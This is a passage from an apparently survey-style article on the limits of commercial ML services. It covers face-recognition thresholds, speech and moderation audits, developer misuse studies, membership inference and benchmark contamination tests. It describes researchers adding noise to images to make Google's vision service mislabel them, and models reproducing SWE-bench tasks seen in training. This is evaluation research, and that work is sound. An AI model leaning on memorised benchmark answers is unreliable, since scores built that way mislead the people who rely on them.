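The 2017 figure and the dates of the two statements come from an ACLU timeline (2018). The website example comes from another ACLU statement, in which the organization asked why Amazon was showing customers a setting it now called unsuitable for identifying individuals.

Amazon maintained that it had told users what level to use. In a passage quoted by The CCTV User Group, Wood described 99% as the level "we recommend in our documentation". Even if the documentation already gave that figure, the company's spokesperson had named a lower one the day before, and its website used an even lower one as an illustration. The written advice was clearer by early 2019. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quotes documentation that allowed police to go below 99% when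 a larger set of candidates was useful, such as in a search for missing people.

Even perfect documentation would not have helped a developer who left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. Amazon defended that default as suitable for a broad set of general uses, in an extract the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Users did not have to state a search's purpose, so a police search started from the same threshold as a search through holiday photographs.

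The ACLU's result also depends on the size of the collection. Searching for 535 politicians among 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so the 28 false matches amount to roughly two per million comparisons, but they affected 5% of the politicians. At the same rate, a search of 850,000 photographs would return an average of 1.8 false matches per person searched for. A safe threshold therefore depends on how many faces the customer stores as well as on what the customer does with the matches.

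Amazon reran the test with 850,000 faces at a 99% threshold and reported no false matches. Comparitech, a product-review site, compared 1,959 American and British politicians with arrest photographs and found no false matches at 95%. These results support Amazon's claim that the setting was the main problem, but they don't measure how many correct matches a higher threshold would lose. Gizmodo found a presentation from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, in which a correct match scored 96.03%, so investigators would not have seen it at a 99% threshold.

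That office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. According to *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the system showed officers the five closest faces however low their scores, and Amazon had worked with the office on the system's design. The office treated the faces as leads for human investigators, which is a defensible way to use a ranked list. But Amazon had little basis for criticizing the ACLU's use of an 80% threshold when it had helped a police customer work without any minimum.

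The ACLU also claimed that the false matches disproportionately affected people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches. If members were falsely matched at random, 11 or more of the 28 would be people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. The arrest photographs may be part of the cause, since a collection with many Black faces contains more lookalikes for a Black politician than for a white one. The test cannot distinguish this effect from a weakness in the model, but a police search would have the same problem in either case.

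Amazon paused sales of its facial recognition technology to police in June 2020. The ACLU (2021) reported that Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021. In later public guidance for AWS customers, Amazon still recommends a 99% similarity threshold where accurate matching is important.

### Noisy pictures and misheard speakers

A researcher can also damage the input step by step until the service fails. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) did this on the demonstration page of Google's image service. They used impulse noise, which replaces a fraction of an image's colour values with the darkest or brightest value. They started at 5% and raised the fraction by 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned either none of its original labels or an unrelated set.

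For 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, an average of 14.25% noise was enough to make the service give a wrong label, and 35% was enough for all of them. It labelled a teapot "biology" and an aeroplane "bird". Across 40 portraits, the service stopped finding the face at an average of 23.8% noise. People could still recognise everything in the pictures.

A noise level of 14.25% is high. Each pixel has three colour values, so if the noise affects them independently, it alters at least one value in 37% of the pixels. Ordinary night photographs are grainy in a different way, although Hosseini and colleagues obtained similar results with Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a small random amount. Some of the new labels were also arguably vague rather than wrong. For example, the service labelled a noisy picture of a gazelle "ecosystem" with 84% confidence.

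When Hosseini and colleagues smoothed the noisy images with a standard filter before sending them, the service returned mostly the original labels. A developer who knew of the weakness could have added that step in an afternoon, without help from Google. The researchers quote Google's promotional description, which does not mention noise, but they did not search its reference pages for a warning. Their study is therefore stronger evidence of the failure than of missing documentation.

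A test from April 2017 also does not show how the service handles noise today. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had become more robust over the years, but that just rotating a picture could still change its labels. Here too, correcting the image before sending it restored most of the original labels.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

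The gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot explain it. The researchers traced it to the part of each system that turns sound into words. Region may have contributed, because the white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from communities in the eastern United States. The warning is useful to a developer with callers in those eastern communities whichever explanation is right. AWS did not publish its card for Transcribe, which discusses the service's limits, until more than two years later.

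*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognition on conversations between nurses and patients receiving care at home, and the gap remained. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking for nurses, two open models and two Amazon services, including one designed for medicine, all did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones. The differences were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

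A related failure affects software that identifies who is speaking. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested Microsoft's Azure service alongside open-source models and found average accuracies of 77.6% for white speakers, 65.8% for Black speakers and 61.2% for Asian speakers. The racial comparison on Azure covered only 24 speakers, the most the service accepted, so it is weak evidence about Azure on its own.

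### Moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent audit of services that help websites filter abusive text. It used more than five million queries to test services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The table gives results for two of the audit's four text collections. Civil Comments contains longer comments by real people, with openly hateful language. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements that insult a group indirectly, without slurs.

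| Service | Open hate missed | Harmless comments flagged | Indirect hate missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

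OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint, since the accuracy the paper reports for the same test implies about 54%. Amazon's row shows that Comprehend missed one in 12 openly hateful comments but half of the indirect ones, so a developer who tested it only on open abuse could underestimate how many hateful comments it would miss.

Another experiment changed only the word for a group of people in tens of thousands of sentences, replacing a majority group with a minority. Most minority words raised the hate score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A service with a threshold of 0.5 could therefore accept a harmless sentence that scores 0.3 and flag it at 0.54 after that one change. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic, although only 200 of them were.

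Some of these errors may come from wrong labels in the collections, since people disagree about what counts as hateful. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly harmless texts that each service had flagged were hateful, and they were unsure about many more. Corrections of that size would lower the error rates but not remove the pattern. The researchers repeated the main experiments in the summer of 2024, a few months after the first round, and got consistent results, so a temporary fault is unlikely.

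Hartmann and colleagues were surprised to find these failures, because researchers had described them for years in models that anyone can download. Earlier tests had also found that Perspective wrongly flagged as hate both replies to hate speech and slurs reclaimed by the people they target. Both problems remained in 2024, though Perspective now had less trouble than its rivals with neutral sentences that mention a group.

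Vendors had stated some limits. Jigsaw, for example, advises against fully automatic moderation because its models make mistakes. But four of the five services did not disclose what type of model they used, and some did not clearly define their categories of abuse. The researchers also asked vendors for better guidance on thresholds, and Perspective's results show how much this could matter. It missed three-quarters of the indirect hate, yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate, but a website's operators have no obvious way to know this without running their own test.

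### One service, two scores

Vendors' own tests are open to the same uncertainty. IBM repeated the parliament test on its own collection, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

Suppose a service labels 1,000 faces and gets 170 wrong. If 700 of the answers have confidence scores above 99% and 24 of those are wrong, the vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 3.4%. That rate excludes the other 300 faces, 146 of which were labeled wrong. The 3.4% figure is relevant to an application that sends uncertain faces to a person, but an application that accepts every answer will have five times as many errors as it suggests.

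The same problem affects language models. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in a reasoning test when it runs inside software adapted to it, and 70% in the test's standard set-up. Both scores would be accurate, but a developer who calls the model without that software should expect a result nearer the lower one.

Instructions and safeguards can also differ between a vendor's products, as they did when Anthropic's changes to Claude Code did not apply to its API. A test of a chatbot on the vendor's website may therefore not show how the same model behaves in a developer's application. Developers need test results from the API, with the settings their applications use.

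### What the tests miss

Controlled tests can miss failures they were not designed to detect. *Gender Shades* used posed portraits of politicians, mostly facing the camera, so it would not have revealed problems with hats or poor light. A vendor can also fix the published failure and leave related ones unfixed. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a study of 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The 2018 improvements in sex labelling were not evidence about performance on that task. The study found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

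The results also go out of date quickly. Rekognition, for example, was updated before its audit was published. Hartmann and colleagues finished their queries in August 2024 and published in 2025, so by December 2026 their error rates describe services as they were more than two years earlier. The test designs stay useful for longer, because a developer can swap one word in a few hundred sentences, or darken a few hundred photographs, and send them to the current version. Testing on the researchers' scale is harder. Some moderation services accept only one query a second, and analyzing which words had caused the errors took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft's service.

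## Studies of the developers who use these services

Controlled tests show how a service fails, but not whether developers run into the failure or guard against it. To find out, researchers have studied the questions developers post online and the programs they publish. Both kinds of study have found many mistakes, but it is harder to tell how many of them better documentation would have prevented.

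### What developers ask

Cummaudo and colleagues collected 1,425 questions from Stack Overflow about the image services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, posted between November 2012 and June 2019. They sorted the questions using two schemes that other researchers had devised for conventional software, one with seven kinds of question and the other with 16 categories of documentation problem. Four people classified 1,375 of the posts, with each post classified once, and the other 50 were each classified nine times to test whether the raters agreed. This made 1,825 classifications, which the paper reports as the number of posts. About 13% of the classifications marked a post as irrelevant, often because it concerned a similarly named Google product for Android phones.

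| Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.1% | A connection closes while a program is working through a batch of images |
| How to do something | 22.3% | Can Google's service return its labels in Spanish? |
| Unexpected results | 16.3% | Text from a page comes back in the wrong order |
| Advice on good practice | 15.1% | How should a developer choose and check a threshold for bananas? |
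| Concepts | 11.0% | Can a service that detects faces also find similar ones? |
| Changes in the service | 1.1% | The same picture gets a different answer than before |

The remaining 2% or so asked for learning materials.

Some of these questions show developers struggling because vendors leave out information they need. One developer found that the boxes Google's service drew around letters were sometimes accurate and sometimes not, often within the same image. The developer asked whether this was normal for a probabilistic system, a bug, or a misreading of the response. A published error rate would have helped answer this. Another developer discovered that Google's service could find faces but not hands or legs, and asked which service could.

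Few developers complained about the documentation itself. Only about a tenth of the classifications fell under the documentation scheme, and nearly half of those, or about 5% of all classifications, concerned missing information. Cummaudo and colleagues suspect that developers don't complain about missing explanations of data and algorithms because they don't know that such explanations should exist. The survey of 104 developers offers some support for this, since they rated conceptual background among the least valuable kinds of content.

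The mix of questions differs from that for ordinary software. In a comparable study of Android questions, how-to questions were the most common, at 28.9%, and error messages were less prominent. Cummaudo and colleagues read the many error messages as a sign that developers have a shallow grasp of the technology. This is doubtful, because an error message often has nothing to do with machine learning. One question they quote is about a Python module that the developer's computer could not find.

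The difference from Android was statistically significant, with a medium-sized effect. But the test assumes independent observations, and a quarter of the data came from 50 posts that raters classified nine times each. The raters also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement was 0.30 for the kind of question and 0.15 for the documentation problem, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another team sorting the same posts could easily get shares that differ by several percentage points.

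The lead author graded the sample of 50 posts on two scales that teachers use to describe levels of understanding. The researchers thought better documentation could answer the questions at the lower levels, but that the rest, 35% on one scale and 12% on the other, called for proper training. Only one person did the grading, and the study did not test whether better documentation would reduce the number of questions.

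Forum posts are also a poor guide to silent changes because developers ask only about changes they notice. The 1.1% share may mean that changes were rare or that most went unnoticed.

### What their code does

In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes that developers had missed in the code of 360 open-source applications that used Google's or Amazon's services. (Chengcheng Wan, who led the study, is not the Wan of the transparency index.) The applications were split evenly between images, language and speech. The researchers chose them from about 1,200 random projects because each tackled a real problem and used the service's answers. They studied the manuals, examined every call to a service in the versions of August 1, 2020, and ran tests to confirm that each suspected misuse made the application less accurate, slower or more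 expensive than an alternative.

About 69% of the applications contained at least one misuse, though the misuses varied widely in severity. The most common, found in 206 applications, was sending files without checking that the service accepted their size and format. None of these applications handled the resulting error, so one oversized photograph could crash the program. Without this category, between 133 and 176 applications (37% to 49%) would still contain a misuse. In many of those, the misuse only slowed the application. For example, 106 of the 120 image applications sent pictures larger than the service needed.

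JournalBot, a diary application, misused the two numbers that Google's sentiment service returned for users' entries. The *score* runs from −1 to 1 and gives the direction of the emotion, while the *magnitude* starts at 0 and gives its strength. If either is close to zero, the text is neutral. JournalBot checked only whether the score was below zero, so an entry about buying milk that scored −0.05 would have brought up a message of encouragement for someone going through a hard time.

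Google's documentation explained that the two numbers should be used together, but 24 of the 62 applications that used the service got this wrong. The researchers then wrote a program to look for the same mistake in 975 other applications and found it in 360. They checked 30 of the program's reports by hand, and one was a false alarm.

Other misuses involved facts that the vendors had left out or only half explained.

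| Misuse | What the vendor had documented | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sentiment score without the magnitude | The rule for combining them | 24 of 62 |
| Sending needlessly large images | Google suggested 640 × 480 pixels; Amazon's tutorial suggested nothing | 106 of 120 |
| Waiting for a speech service designed for long recordings | The permitted length, but not how much slower it was | 7 of 9 |
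| Using the reader for short text on whole pages | No clear account of the difference in accuracy | 6 of 52 |

The last row is the strongest argument for better documentation. Google offered one service for short text in images and another for documents. In the researchers' tests, the short-text service misread about 18% of handwritten paragraphs and muddled pages with several columns, while the document service made almost no mistakes. Google could have added a sentence to the manual explaining which one developers should choose.

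But the share of developers who broke the documented sentiment rule was more than three times the share who chose the wrong text reader. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and the sentiment mistake may be easier to make. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that complete documentation would be enough for developers to use these services correctly. Google might have prevented more errors by returning the word "neutral" along with the two numbers.

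Wan and colleagues established that the misuses were real, and several developers confirmed the bugs. The researchers could not see which documentation pages a developer had read. Many of the applications were new, and some may have had hardly any users, so the 69% misuse rate may not hold for commercial software with a testing department.

### Thirty-five failures sorted by cause

Keeper, a later tool from the same group, runs applications to look for failures. *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a fire alarm called Phoenix, which sends a photograph to Google's image service and sounds if "fire" is among the first three labels. Keeper analyses the program and finds that the alarm depends on that word. It then searches the web for pictures of fire and feeds them to the program. If fewer than 75% set off the alarm,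 Keeper reports a failure and looks for related labels that would help.

Only 41% of the fire pictures triggered Phoenix. For many of the others, the service had returned "flame", a correct label that Phoenix did not check for. After Keeper added "flame" and "ash" to the condition, 85% of the pictures triggered the alarm. This improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Keeper chose the extra labels and measured the result on the same pictures.

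Keeper found 35 failures in 25 of 63 applications. The researchers recorded a cause for each, so readers can judge roughly where documentation would have helped.

| Cause | Failures | Could documentation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding errors, such as typos or assuming that a list is never empty | 10 | Mostly not |
| Missing or non-existent labels | 10 | Partly, with a list of labels and examples |
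| Badly chosen sentiment thresholds | 9 | Google already explained how to read the numbers |
| Limits of the service itself | 6 | No, but a warning could have led the developer to another service |

Vendors could have helped developers most with labels. Google's service had nearly 20,000 of them, and one developer's program checked for "pants" and "clothes" when the service could only return "trousers" and "clothing". A searchable list would have exposed that mistake immediately. It would not have helped the developer of Phoenix, because "fire" was a valid label. That developer needed to know that the service often labels a fire as "flame". A vendor could show this with examples, but it is easier to discover by testing.

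In the 45 applications that both studies covered, Keeper found 32 failures, only three of which the earlier reading of the code had caught. Each method appears to miss many faults, so the true share of applications with some fault may well be above 69%. However, most of the 63 applications were research projects, demonstrations or weekend programming contest entries, and 47 had no stars, GitHub's mark of approval from other users.

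### Applications built on language models

Language models give developers more freedom and fewer fixed rules. *LIDL* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for locating defects in software that uses these models. It points out that an application's behaviour depends on the code, the prompts, the model's outputs and the context at the time. A developer looking for a fault has to consider all four.

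Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications as they stood on May 22, 2024. All of them used retrieval-augmented generation, where the program searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The researchers reviewed more than 3,000 problem reports, confirmed 320 defects, then searched all the applications for similar ones. They ended up with 546 defects of 18 types, and 77 of the applications had more than three types.

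In the most common defect, found in 85 applications, the program could send more text than the model accepts, so part of the text was cut off. In the second most common, found in 83, the program passed on files without checking that the model could read them. One of these applications, PDF-ChatBot, treated a scanned document as if it were empty. According to Shao and colleagues, specifications for language models mainly cover input length and file types, with little about what the text inside must look like. Developers thus broke the documented limit on length about as often as the undocumented requirements for content.

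Later models accept much longer inputs, so the first figure is probably lower today. But an application that adds every exchange to its history will eventually reach any fixed limit. One of the applications, Quivr, reached a 4,096-token limit after three or four rounds of conversation.

Shao and colleagues sort eight of the 18 types, including both of these, under the heading of misunderstood interface specifications, and these eight make up about half of all the defects. Vendors are not responsible for all of that half, because the heading also covers faults in the developer's own design, such as cutting tables in two when storing documents or overwriting one document with another on the same topic.

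Other defects come from variation in a model's output, which documentation cannot remove. The finance module of an application called h2oGPT needed answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data. The model usually supplied them, but it occasionally used a different format, which crashed the program, or left out a dollar sign. If a vendor published how often such errors happen, developers would know how much effort to put into checking for them, but they would still have to write the checks.

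Shao and colleagues counted a failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts of the application worked together, without altering the model itself. Their study therefore cannot show how many failures are unavoidable. Chengcheng Wan also took part in this study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier ones.

None of these studies gave similar developers the same service with different documentation and compared the programs they wrote, so they can't measure how much documentation helps. They do support the conclusion that developers often make mistakes when using these services, and that missing information plausibly caused some of those mistakes but is unlikely to have caused many others.

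### Choosing a threshold

Developers who cannot get failure rates from the vendor can measure them on their own data. The most common reason to do so is to choose a threshold, and Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) built a tool for this in *Threshy*. In their example, an imaginary developer, Nina, is programming a robot to pick ripe tomatoes. Missing a ripe tomato hardly matters because the robot passes twice a week, but picking an unripe one wastes it.

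Suppose an unripe tomato costs the farm 20 cents and a missed ripe one costs 1 cent. If the service's score *p* were the true chance that a tomato is ripe, picking it would cost 20(1 − *p*) cents on average and leaving it would cost *p* cents. The robot should pick when

20(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 20/21, or about 0.95.

With calibrated scores, Nina could set the threshold from the two costs alone. But vendors rarely say whether their scores are calibrated, so she has to find out which score corresponds to a 95% chance on her own farm, which might be 0.7 or 0.99. She also can't reuse a threshold from another service. In an example with two spam filters, legitimate emails cluster around a score of 0.12 in one and 0.65 in the other.

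In the example, the farmer photographs 1,000 tomatoes and labels each by hand. Nina runs the photographs through the service and gives Threshy the true labels, the predicted labels and the scores. She then enters the cost of each kind of mistake, and an optimisation program proposes a threshold for each label. She can adjust the thresholds and save them in a settings file.

The main expense is labelling, which would take nearly three hours for 1,000 photographs at ten seconds each, besides the time to take them. At Google's 2020 prices, 1,000 image requests cost $1.50 to $3.50. The labels remain valid when the vendor changes the model, so later tests require paying only for the requests. Cummaudo and colleagues had not yet tried Threshy with working developers when they published it, so they report no measured benefit. Its arithmetic is sound, but it helps only developers who realise that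 the default threshold needs attention.

### Wrappers and automatic checks

A wrapper is code that sits between an application and a service and corrects what passes through. Some wrappers work on the input, such as one Wan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that shrinks large images to 640 × 480 pixels in about 0.03 seconds. In a test with 100 photographs, accuracy stopped improving at that size, while larger pictures took longer to process. Their wrappers for speech and text choose the faster version of a service whenever the input is short enough. Switching to the faster version in an application that writes up meetings would have cut one step from 410 seconds to about one second.

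Wrappers can also adapt a service's output. In *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs*, Wan, Liu and colleagues propose an adapter that converts the output at run time into a form that suits the application. For Phoenix, such an adapter might change "flame" to "fire" before the alarm program checked the label.

A wrapper around a language model can test the model's answer and ask again if it fails. Shao and colleagues tried 1,534 requests on DB-GPT, which translates plain questions into database queries. About 370 of the queries contained syntax errors, and the application only displayed an unhelpful error message. Fixed rules, or a second attempt in which the model received the error message, could repair 27% of the faulty queries. That is about 100 repairs, each needing at most one extra request, but some 270 queries would still have failed. A query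 without syntax errors can also fetch the wrong data, which this check would not detect.

A wrapper can also send probes at intervals and warn the developer of silent changes. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) proposes a software design for protecting applications from services that evolve, and Threshy implements one component of it. The developer has to decide how large a difference should trigger a warning. For text answers, this requires the statistical tests used when answers vary.

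*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* describes a simple way for developers to measure how well an image's labels survive rotation. The measure gives each original label a weight equal to its share of the total confidence, then reduces the weight in proportion if the label's score falls, and to zero if the label disappears. In one example, the score for "font" fell from 78 to 71, which reduced its weight from 15.7 to 14.3. The weights of all the surviving labels added up to 63.8 out of 100. A developer might accept the labels of any image that scores above, say, 95 and check the rest by hand.

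Other tools inspect the code before anyone runs it. *The Specification, Detection, and Refactoring of Machine Learning Service Misuses*, by Ben Amor, reports a test of a detector on 107 projects. It found 97% of the misuses, and 96.7% of its warnings were correct. Ben Amor also used language models to repair the faults, which took an average of 3.9 seconds, but their precision was at most 82%, so a developer would still need to review the repairs. *MLmisFinder* (2026) also defines misuses and presents a method for detecting them. Such tools detect only mistakes that have already been described. They can find a program that ignores the magnitude of a sentiment, but not one that relies on a service in light too poor for that service.

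### Using several services together

A developer can also send each input to two or three services and accept an answer only when the services agree. This multiplies the fees and makes the application wait for the slowest reply. The developer must also decide what counts as agreement. The image services that Cummaudo and colleagues compared seldom gave the same top label, so a program that required identical labels would have rejected most images.

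*Improved Usage of Pre-Trained Machine Learning Models Abstracted through Software Components* (Cummaudo, 2021) includes a method that first groups labels with related meanings, so that "car" and "automobile" can reinforce each other. It then divides the places in the final list among the groups, much as proportional representation divides seats among parties.

How much a second service improves accuracy depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each service is wrong on 10% of photographs and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. If both are wrong on the same dark photographs, the figure stays at 10%, and their agreement will make the wrong labels look more trustworthy. Knowing what data each vendor used would help a developer guess which case applies. Without that information, the developer still needs the hand-labelled test set that a single service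 would require.

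## Experiments that try to infer hidden training data

When a vendor doesn't disclose what data went into a model, developers can look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training set. Related tests look for overlap between training and test data, and some researchers check whether a model can reproduce long passages from known books. The tester has to supply the text in every case, so these experiments can confirm a suspected source but can't produce a full list of sources.

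### Recognising a single text

Training makes a model assign higher probabilities to the texts it learns from. The simplest membership test averages the log-probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens, and classifies the text as training data if the average is above a threshold. But a repetitive text, such as a nursery rhyme, is probable under any model, even one that wasn't trained on it. Better tests correct for this, for instance by comparing the average with a second model's, or with how far a compression program can shrink the text.

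In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a separate portion not used for training, so the researchers knew which texts the tests should identify. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the whole Pile, the best test scored 0.558 on the largest model, and only code from GitHub produced scores above 0.6.

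One reason is that language models are usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. Another is that texts outside the training data often share wording with it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles not used for training also occurred in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, often when comparing old training texts with newer unseen ones. When Duan and colleagues did the same, using Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onward as the unseen texts, the best score for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The tests probably detected new names and topics as well as membership. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether the difference in dates explains all of the earlier success.

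### The missing comparison

To show that a vendor trained a model on a text, a tester needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag the text if the model had not been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the text, and outsiders lack the data, the procedure and usually the money.

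Testers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each. Texts from after the model's cutoff date differ from older ones, as the Wikipedia experiment showed. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the vendor may have collected a website long before that date, and then neither group was in the training data.

An author could also test whether a model was trained on a published book by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the published text and to unpublished alternatives. Zhang and colleagues ask readers to imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a vendor removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because its training data included reviews, encyclopaedia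 articles and fan sites. The test would wrongly indicate that the vendor had trained on the book.

This objection doesn't apply to text that a publisher has prepared in advance. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 random strings and hides it in an article. If the model wasn't trained on the string, the string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first and at most a *k*/1,000 chance of ranking in the top *k*. The calculation requires no second model. But the publisher has to plant the string before the vendor collects the page, so a developer can't use the method to find out what is already in a model.

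*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to existing tests that guarantees a limit on the expected share of mistakes among the texts a test flags. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how the model treats unseen texts, and Zhang and colleagues dispute that estimate for commercial models.

### Stronger tests on open models

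Later researchers examined whether stronger tests would be more accurate. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models with up to a billion parameters, which required training many comparison models. The test beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is published in full. The best average AUC was 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material.

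An average score also doesn't show how well a test performs when a false accusation would do serious harm. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should instead report how many training texts a test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few unseen ones.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard in an unusually well-controlled experiment. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to insert into the training data and left the other out. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it provided the comparison that outsiders lack for commercial models.

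Even with this comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of new documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. An improved version caught 8.8%. If the main test were applied to 1,000 documents, half of them from the training data, it would flag about 19 of the 500 training documents and 5 of the others, so roughly one in five flagged documents would be a false positive. If only 20 of the 1,000 were from the training data, it would flag about ten unseen documents and, on average, less than one training document.

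Repetition made documents easier to detect. The test caught 79% of papers inserted eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Testing a whole collection also helped. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When they used an earlier published version of the model for comparison, they needed 87 pairs.

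These collection tests can produce false positives if the unseen texts are of a different kind from the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers, which they had never inserted into the training data, with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had become more familiar with research papers in general, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

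### The order test

Testing whether a model was trained on a benchmark is easier in one respect, because the benchmark's questions are published in an order that is often arbitrary. When it is, a model should assign that order a higher probability than other orders only if it has memorised parts of the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

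The tester joins the questions in their published order and computes the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The tester then shuffles the questions *m* times, computes the probability of each shuffled version, and counts the shuffles that are at least as probable as the original. The p-value is

(1 + number at least as probable) / (*m* + 1).

If a tester compares the published order with 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them at least as high a probability, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will rank in the top three 3% of the time. The tester therefore knows the false-positive rate, which ordinary membership tests do not provide, without training another model.

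With *m* shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(*m* + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a second version that splits the benchmark into about 50 blocks and shuffles the questions within each. For every block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then tests whether the average difference is above zero.

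To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in which they had planted ten benchmarks. The test missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further trials, the limit of reliable detection was around four copies.

They then tested four open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread overlap. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which they considered borderline given the number of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same method and flagged several datasets in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. If a benchmark groups related questions together, a model may prefer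 the published order without having seen it. But Gemma 7B's base model was not flagged, which suggests that such grouping does not fully explain the results.

The order test can miss a benchmark that the vendor shuffled, translated or paraphrased before training. It also needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which many commercial services withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a method that works without these probabilities by looking for sequences that appear in both the model's answers and the benchmark. Its contamination score performs about as well as those of several methods that need fuller access, but it lacks the order test's simple guarantee against false alarms.

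### Benchmarks that commercial models have seen

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark that tests whether models can repair real bugs in public software. Models' answers were enough evidence that they had seen some of its tasks in training. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original programmer's repair or exact details of the problem description. Models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, because some of the benchmark's tests check for details that the description leaves out.

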